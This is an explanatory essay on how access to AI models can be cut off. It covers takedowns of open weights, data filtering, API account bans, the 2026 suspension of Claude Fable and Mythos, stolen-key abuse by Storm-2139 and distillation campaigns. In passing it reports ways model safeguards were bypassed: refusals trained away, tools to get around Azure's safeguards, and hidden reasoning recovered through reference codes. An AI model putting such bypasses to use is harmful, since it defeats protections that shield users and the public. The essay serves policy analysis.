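Suppose that 1,000 people download a model, roughly the number of downloads GPT-4chan had, and that each has a 1 percent chance of keeping it:

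(1 − 0.01)^1,000 = 0.99^1,000 = about 0.00004

That is about 1 chance in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. The table gives the result for other numbers of people, with p still at 1 percent.

| People who downloaded the file | Chance that no copy survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent |
| 69 | 50 percent |
| 200 | 13 percent |
| 433 | 1.3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent |

Fast removal matters a great deal in the top rows of the table. A repository that removes a model after 10 downloads will probably eliminate it, but one that waits until 433 downloads, the average for the deepfake models on Civitai, almost certainly will not.

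The formula's assumptions often fail. One is that each download comes from a different person. If automatic tests at ten companies produced all 1,000 downloads, the correct N would be 10, and the chance that no copy survives would be 90 percent.

People also do not decide independently whether to keep copies. Civitai's announcement prompted users to save models they might otherwise have ignored, which raised p for everyone at once. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a group whose members deliberately keep copies of open models that might disappear. A single decision can also remove many copies, for instance if most of them are on one company's servers and it deletes them.

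Finally, a surviving copy may be of no use to anyone else, because its owner may have forgotten it or may refuse to share it. The calculation gives the chance that every copy of a model is gone, which is a much stricter test than whether an ordinary person can still find one.

### Recognising a model that returns

A repository can easily block exact copies of a file it has removed. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and rejects any upload with the same hash. But changing a single weight in a model with 70 billion of them changes the hash, so the altered copy is not blocked.

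Websites that host pictures had the same problem and largely solved it. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, calculates a fingerprint from a picture's visible patterns. Shrinking or slightly altering the picture barely changes those patterns, so the copy still matches.

Models have no appearance to compare, and the similarity of their weights is an unreliable guide to whether they behave alike. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes almost all of the file's contents, but the model's answers stay much the same. Conversely, a little fine-tuning may barely change the weights yet remove the model's refusals. A LoRA file contains only the changes to the weights, so it may look nothing like the file of the model it modifies.

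A repository could compare two sets of weights statistically, or give both models the same prompts and compare their outputs. Either method may show that the models are related, but a model related to a dangerous one may be harmless. Hugging Face hosts so many Qwen derivatives that a filter blocking every close relative of one harmful variant could block thousands of harmless ones.

The alternative is to test what every model can do. Suppose each test takes ten minutes on one machine:

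3.27 million models × 10 minutes = about 545,000 hours

One machine would need 62 years, but 1,000 machines would need only 23 days. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 models in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day, and 18 machines testing at the same speed could keep up with these new uploads.

The largest models would take much longer to screen and need far more memory, and ten minutes is not enough to judge whether a model gives real help with biological weapons. Still, a company of Hugging Face's size could probably afford to screen most small models for obvious problems. Writing tests that separate harmful models from useful ones is harder. Malicious code is easier to find because a scanner can look for programs that don't belong in a weight file.

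### What a removal still achieves

Removal mainly affects casual users. Someone who wants to make a sexual picture of a classmate may try the first free tool in a search and give up if it is gone. The requests to the AI Forensics Spaces suggest that many people behave this way, since these Spaces looked like ordinary image editors and did not advertise any sexual use. A person who has to find an archive, download a large file and install software faces more obstacles, even if none is very difficult.

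When a repository removes a model, it also removes the model's page, including the description, sample pictures and users' advice, and the author can no longer publish corrections there. After people moved Civitai's models to an archive on Hugging Face, a public search tool soon appeared that made them easier to find. Removing such a tool might reduce use of the models more than removing any one file.

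Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that such obstacles reduce harm even when they cannot prevent it, and that repositories add to the harm by leaving up models made for sexual deepfakes. Their argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after Civitai's ban. Before-and-after measurements do exist for Kiwi Farms, which lost about half of its traffic.

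Obscure variants are the best targets for removal. Many models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. Under the assumptions above, a repository that removed one of these would have at least a 13 percent chance of eliminating every copy, and a much better chance if most of the downloads were automatic. Even if a few copies survived, their owners might never repost them.

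The usual objection to removing weights is that a determined group needs only one copy, which is largely true of a group trying to build a weapon. Its members can download a model before anyone reports it, or get it from someone who has it, and rent machines to run it. Removal might delay them by a few days. They may not need that model anyway, since a newer one may soon do the same job.

The reply is much less convincing for deepfakes and harassment, where thousands of people each do some of the damage. If removing a model from a repository stops half of them, it prevents a great deal of harm, even though the other half still have the model.

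### Measures before publication

A developer has far more control over a model's weights while it has the only copy. It can stage the release by giving access to a few people first and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text model. It published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for misuse along the way.

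Giving testers the weights is risky, however. If 50 testers each have a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99^50 = about 40 percent

Meta's controlled release of LLaMA failed in this way. A developer can avoid the risk by letting testers use the model through an API instead of giving them the file.

A developer can also test the model in the altered form that criminals might use. Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The copy still fell short of the level that OpenAI treats as high risk, so the company released the original. Testing an altered copy is more realistic than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

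Refusals do little to protect an open-weight model. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

Filtering the training data may work better, because it keeps the model from learning a harmful skill. Kamachee and colleagues compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI removed sexual pictures from the training data of DALL-E 2 and offered the model only through its own service. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a collection that included sexual pictures and child abuse images, and published the weights with a filter that users could easily switch off. Variants of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for sexual deepfakes, but the researchers found no evidence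 that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make them on a large scale.

The comparison can't show which precaution mattered more, because DALL-E 2 had both filtered data and a closed service. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering separately in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents relevant to biological weapons. When they then trained the filtered models on the missing material, the models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

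A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, so a group with the right documents could get around the filter. Filtering is also likely to be less useful against hacking, because a model needs many of the same skills to write and repair ordinary software.

A few developers could make a large difference to deepfake videos. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of its models in October 2025 for variants of ten popular video models. Variants of Alibaba's Wan 2.x made up 62 percent of the results for sexual content. If Alibaba had filtered Wan's training data well, these variants would have been harder to make, and Civitai would have had fewer to remove.

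The need for such precautions is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse images, discovered 3,440 realistic AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that in June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban, due to apply from 2 December, on AI systems without reasonable safeguards against making such material. Developers can add better safeguards to future models, but people have already downloaded Wan 2.x and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

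## Cutting off access to models on a provider's machines

Developers have to get a model's safeguards right before publishing its weights. If they instead keep the weights and sell access through an API, they can correct mistakes later, because every request passes through machines they control or rent. They can refuse one request, close one customer's account or switch the model off for everyone.

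### From a suspicious request to a closed account

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists automated tools, the company's own enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as ways of finding misuse. Investigators then study the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. Tips can matter as much as automated tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp.

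The main automated tool is a classifier, a program that scores requests and answers for signs of misuse. It can miss a scheme in which every message looks innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and its deception of users for money was not apparent from any single conversation.

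A customer's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. If a thief is using the key, the provider can revoke it and give the real customer a new one without closing the account.

| Measure | Who loses access | Common way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Nobody | Rewording the request |
| Limiting the rate of requests | Nobody, but heavy users get fewer answers | Using several accounts |
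| Checking identity | Customers who cannot prove who they are | An account in someone else's name |
| Revoking a key | Whoever is using that key | Another stolen key |
| Closing an account | One customer | A new account |
| Blocking a region | Everyone who appears to connect from it | A VPN or a reseller |
| Withdrawing the model | Everyone | A different model |

### Withdrawing a model for everyone

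The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a withdrawal can take effect. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By 10:29 p.m., a little over five hours later, the Associated Press had reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) that both models were offline.

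Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, about a week after Meta announced the model, people made copies that later takedown notices could not remove. Users of Fable had no copies of the weights, so they lost access to the model as soon as Anthropic stopped running it.

A withdrawal is also easy to reverse, because the developer still has the weights. The government lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

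The speed doesn't show whether the decision was right. Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. If that was correct, anyone looking for those flaws could have used another model, while every legitimate user of Fable lost access.

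### What account bans have achieved

OpenAI (2025) says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive users between February 2024 and October 2025. The total includes only networks the company chose to report, so it does not show how many abusers OpenAI missed or how much harm the bans prevented. Anthropic likewise says its September 2026 report covers notable cases, not typical misuse.

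In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators had set up a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these operators used ChatGPT to write audio scripts and forge documents that looked like leaks. Some of the resulting rumours spread so far that officials publicly denied them.

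The Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. The operators had used ChatGPT to polish some of the writing. Their social media comments attracted little attention.

Losing ChatGPT would not necessarily have stopped either campaign. Much of the Social Research Center's published work was original research by its employees, and people can write articles and pitches without AI. OpenAI said the operations closely resembled complex operations that predate AI. The bans probably made the work slower and more expensive, but there are no figures on what the operators did afterwards.

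In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The model refused. The operators went ahead without ChatGPT, and about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other documents mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operators' own machines, where OpenAI could not switch them off.

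The campaign had little success. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, by the user's own count. In a separate Russian operation, one ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them online, with views ranging from 57 to more than 150,000. Since the text came from the same model, OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how many followers each account had. Removing a campaign's social media accounts may therefore limit it more than cutting off the model that writes its posts.

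Bans could be more disruptive to hackers who build a model into their daily operations. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, then rewrote the software until it went undetected. The group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Without a capable model, its members would have to do this work by hand. But they could connect the same system to another provider's model, which is one reason Anthropic shares what it learns with other companies.

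### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Banned users often return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that came back after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Opening a new account requires little more than an email address, a phone number and a means of payment, all of which criminals can buy.

A stolen key is even more convenient for attackers, because it belongs to a customer with a good record. In a series of break-ins that Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters criminal group, attackers stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

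Microsoft has gone to court over this kind of theft. In July 2024, according to the security news site teiss, it discovered that people were using its customers' keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had found the keys in public sources. Some members wrote tools to bypass the service's safeguards, and others sold access to users who made sexual images, often of celebrities.

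Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains what the company did next:

1. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.
2. The court let it seize a website that was central to the operation.
3. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers with names.
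4. In February it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* relied on laws against computer intrusion, breaking digital locks and misusing trademarks, none of which is specific to AI. Resellers of stolen access need a place where customers can find them, so the seizure was an ordinary website takedown. The seizure also exposed people whom Microsoft could not have identified by revoking keys.

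Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group's ability to operate, but it has not published before-and-after counts of stolen keys or images. The main evidence of deterrence is the members' reaction, which deserves some weight because arrests and fear of arrest also seem to have driven some operators out of the DDoS-for-hire business. Even so, about five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit, and the group had reportedly targeted other AI providers.

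### Regional blocks and Chinese-owned customers

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China. The Russian and Iranian operators it banned in October connected through VPNs, which hid their locations. Two groups of Chinese accounts that the company banned for posting about American data centres and tariffs also used VPNs, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Blocking internet addresses therefore mainly stops people who don't try to get around it.

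Regional restrictions are still useful, because a provider can close an account for evading them without proving any other misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned researchers on these grounds after they had used Claude to redesign toxins as part of state-supported programmes. Their stated aims were largely medical, and the company's biological classifier had let most of the work through.

Anthropic also bars use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries. A Singapore firm that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its staff worked in Singapore.

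A provider cannot tell from a customer's internet address who owns the company, so it has to examine business records. Owners can hide behind a shell company. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax used one to run a service that resold access to American models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Users of a closed model never have its weights, but they can save its answers and train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones. If a competitor distills a closed model without permission, some of that model's abilities remain in weights that the provider cannot withdraw.

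In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the accounts had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer, and that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

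A single request would have looked harmless. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request many business customers might make. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The copying continued after it was exposed. By September, Anthropic had attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It gave totals for five of them, and the last column shows a daily average calculated from each total.

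| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total was more than nine times the combined total of the three companies in the February report. It first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, parts of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers run many of these pools, and one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning accounts one at a time does little against a reseller of that size.

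The time it takes to find each account matters a great deal. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 = about 860 exchanges per account per day

At that rate, collecting 151 million answers would take about 5,900 accounts if each lasted 30 days, but about 176,000 if each lasted one day. A provider that cannot prevent new accounts can still make copying much harder by finding them sooner.

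Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can ban all the accounts together. The full text of Claude's reasoning is more useful for training than a summary, so Anthropic gives users a summary instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full text from a reference code attached to each answer, and Anthropic says it is introducing new defences against this.

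Better safeguards on one model can also lead those copying it to copy another instead. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

Anthropic competes with these developers and has long supported export controls on China, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither set of disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers in training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but nobody outside Alibaba can say how good those models would have been without them.

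### When a cloud company drops a customer

Many companies that offer AI models run them on rented machines, as do many people who have downloaded a model. The cloud company that rents out the machines can shut them down, much as a web host can disconnect a site.

The best-known example is Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network that was popular on the American right. Some of the people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had used Parler. Amazon's cloud business had sent the company 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and three days after the attack it announced that it would suspend Parler's account. Parler went offline and sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned on 15 February, after about five weeks offline, with a smaller American host, SkySilk.

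A customer running a downloaded model could probably move to another provider much faster than Parler, which had to rebuild a system for millions of users. One server with eight suitable processors can run a compressed version of Kimi K3, and a customer who has kept the weights can rent such a server from another company, possibly on the same day.

Microsoft took narrower action against an Israeli military unit in 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued to provide other services to the country.

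By then, the recordings had apparently been moved. The Guardian reported that the unit had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its rule against mass surveillance of civilians seven weeks after the article, which gave the unit ample time to move its data elsewhere.

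### What a cloud company can see

Microsoft said it had not looked at the Israeli unit's stored data during its review, because its privacy commitments prevented it. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. A cloud company investigating an AI customer would have much the same evidence:

- the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses
- the number and type of processors the customer rents, and for how long
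- the amount of data going in and out, and often where it comes from or goes

This might reveal that a customer had downloaded 1.4 terabytes from Hugging Face and rented a server large enough to run Kimi K3. It would not show whether the customer was asking about vaccines or weapons, because requests normally travel encrypted to the customer's own program. The cloud company could try to inspect the machine's memory or disks, but its contracts usually forbid this without good reason, and some newer processors can encrypt their memory so the company cannot read it.

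Training a very large model is easier to notice. Suppose someone needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each processor manages 400 trillion a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million processor-hours

A training run that large would occupy 10,000 processors for more than nine months, and few customers place such an order. But a customer running a finished model on eight processors looks like thousands of ordinary businesses.

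### Rules for identifying cloud customers

American officials have tried since 2021 to make cloud companies find out who their foreign customers are. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to write rules requiring this. Officials were concerned at the time that foreign hackers rented American servers under false names, attacked from them and disappeared before investigators could respond.

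Under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, cloud companies would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order provisionally applied this to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The companies would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The rule would have let the department restrict accounts from particular countries or customers with a pattern of abuse.

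It appears never to have issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. As of December 2026, American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to verify their foreign customers, although they must still obey sanctions and export controls. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres covers some users of American chips, a much smaller group.

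The draft rule would have made it easier to trace a customer after an attack and harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. It would have done little to identify people running dangerous models, because the reporting duty covered only training. The rule also exempted American customers, and anyone could have avoided it by renting from an independent foreign company.

After the June order on Fable and Mythos, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. A provider that could check nationality reliably might have kept the models running for Americans.

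### How much a banned user loses

A user banned by one American provider can try another. If every provider of the best closed models refuses, the user can turn to an open-weight model, either running it privately or using it through a company that hosts it.

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were Chinese, and they were not far behind the American closed models. Hugging Face's autumn review put the delay at two to five months on some tests. If the delay is five months, the effect of a ban depends on the age of the closed model:

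| Time since the closed model's release | Wait for an open-weight model of similar ability |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 months or more | None |

The user also can't use new closed models, so a permanent ban keeps them up to five months behind as long as the gap stays the same. This could matter in cybersecurity, where a few months may be enough for companies to fix flaws that only the newest models can find. It matters much less for writing propaganda or scam messages, which older models already do well.

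Test scores can understate how much someone loses by switching from a closed service to an open-weight model. Closed services often include convenient tools and need no technical knowledge, and an open-weight model that matches them on a published test may be less reliable on long tasks. But for harmful work, the scores may overstate the loss. GLM-5.3 rarely if ever refuses once someone has removed its safeguards, so it may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model that refuses. Zhipu similarly abandoned Fable for models with weaker safeguards.

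Some banned users may be using a closed model without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek relayed some from a technician handling data from a Russian defence agency, who could not have opened an account with Anthropic.

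### Private companies as gatekeepers

A few firms can now decide who may use a tool that people rely on for writing, programming and research. Matthew Prince's objection to his own decision on the Daily Stormer also applies here, because a company can drop a customer without a hearing, under terms it wrote itself. When the government ordered Anthropic to disable Fable, the company complained that the order was not part of a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's customers could reasonably ask for such a process before it closes their accounts.

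Providers can reply that courts are too slow to stop fraud and hacking while they are happening, and that a user whom one company bans unfairly can go to a competitor. The second argument becomes weaker as companies share more information about suspicious users, because one company's mistake could then get a user banned everywhere. Providers could address much of the problem without needing a court order for every ban if they published their rules, gave specific reasons for bans and allowed appeals to someone outside the company.

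Detecting misuse also involves looking at what customers write. Anthropic's September report describes one user's analysis of footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, China, and another user's confidential research reports. The first user thought the footage was going to Moonshot and had never agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic acknowledges that AI providers have a view "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

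The case for some monitoring is strong, since a provider that kept no records could not have found the toxin research or the fake dating apps. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not keep their data, and Anthropic reports that state-linked researchers have abused these agreements. But a provider can look for misuse without keeping everything, by having software examine most conversations, deleting them after a fixed period and letting staff read only those the software flags.

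Even an accurate system will flag many innocent people if abusers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are abusers, and its classifier catches 99 percent of the abusers but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 abusers

9,999,000 × 0.001 = about 10,000 innocent users

If the provider banned everyone the classifier flagged, about ten innocent people would lose their accounts for every abuser. In a case The New York Times reported in 2022, Google closed the account of a father who had photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor, and refused to restore it even after the police cleared him.

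Providers usually try to avoid wrongful bans by using the classifier only to choose cases for review, and by starting with a refusal, a lower rate limit or an identity check. Wrongful bans also do less lasting damage if the provider keeps the customer's files and can restore the account. Avoiding wrongful bans is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic examined a month of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Under its regional rules, the harmless researchers had no more right to use Claude than the others.

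Another worry for people outside the United States is that the US government can cut off their access. The June order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees and citizens of American allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. The order followed reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The letter to Anthropic gave no details.

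American officials would answer that any government may restrict exports it considers dangerous, and that this order lasted less than three weeks. A hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable could not have known the order would be so short. It could protect itself by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own machines, though the quality would be somewhat lower. A government that wants this protection for its hospitals has a reason to keep powerful weights freely available, even though people whom American providers have banned can use them too.
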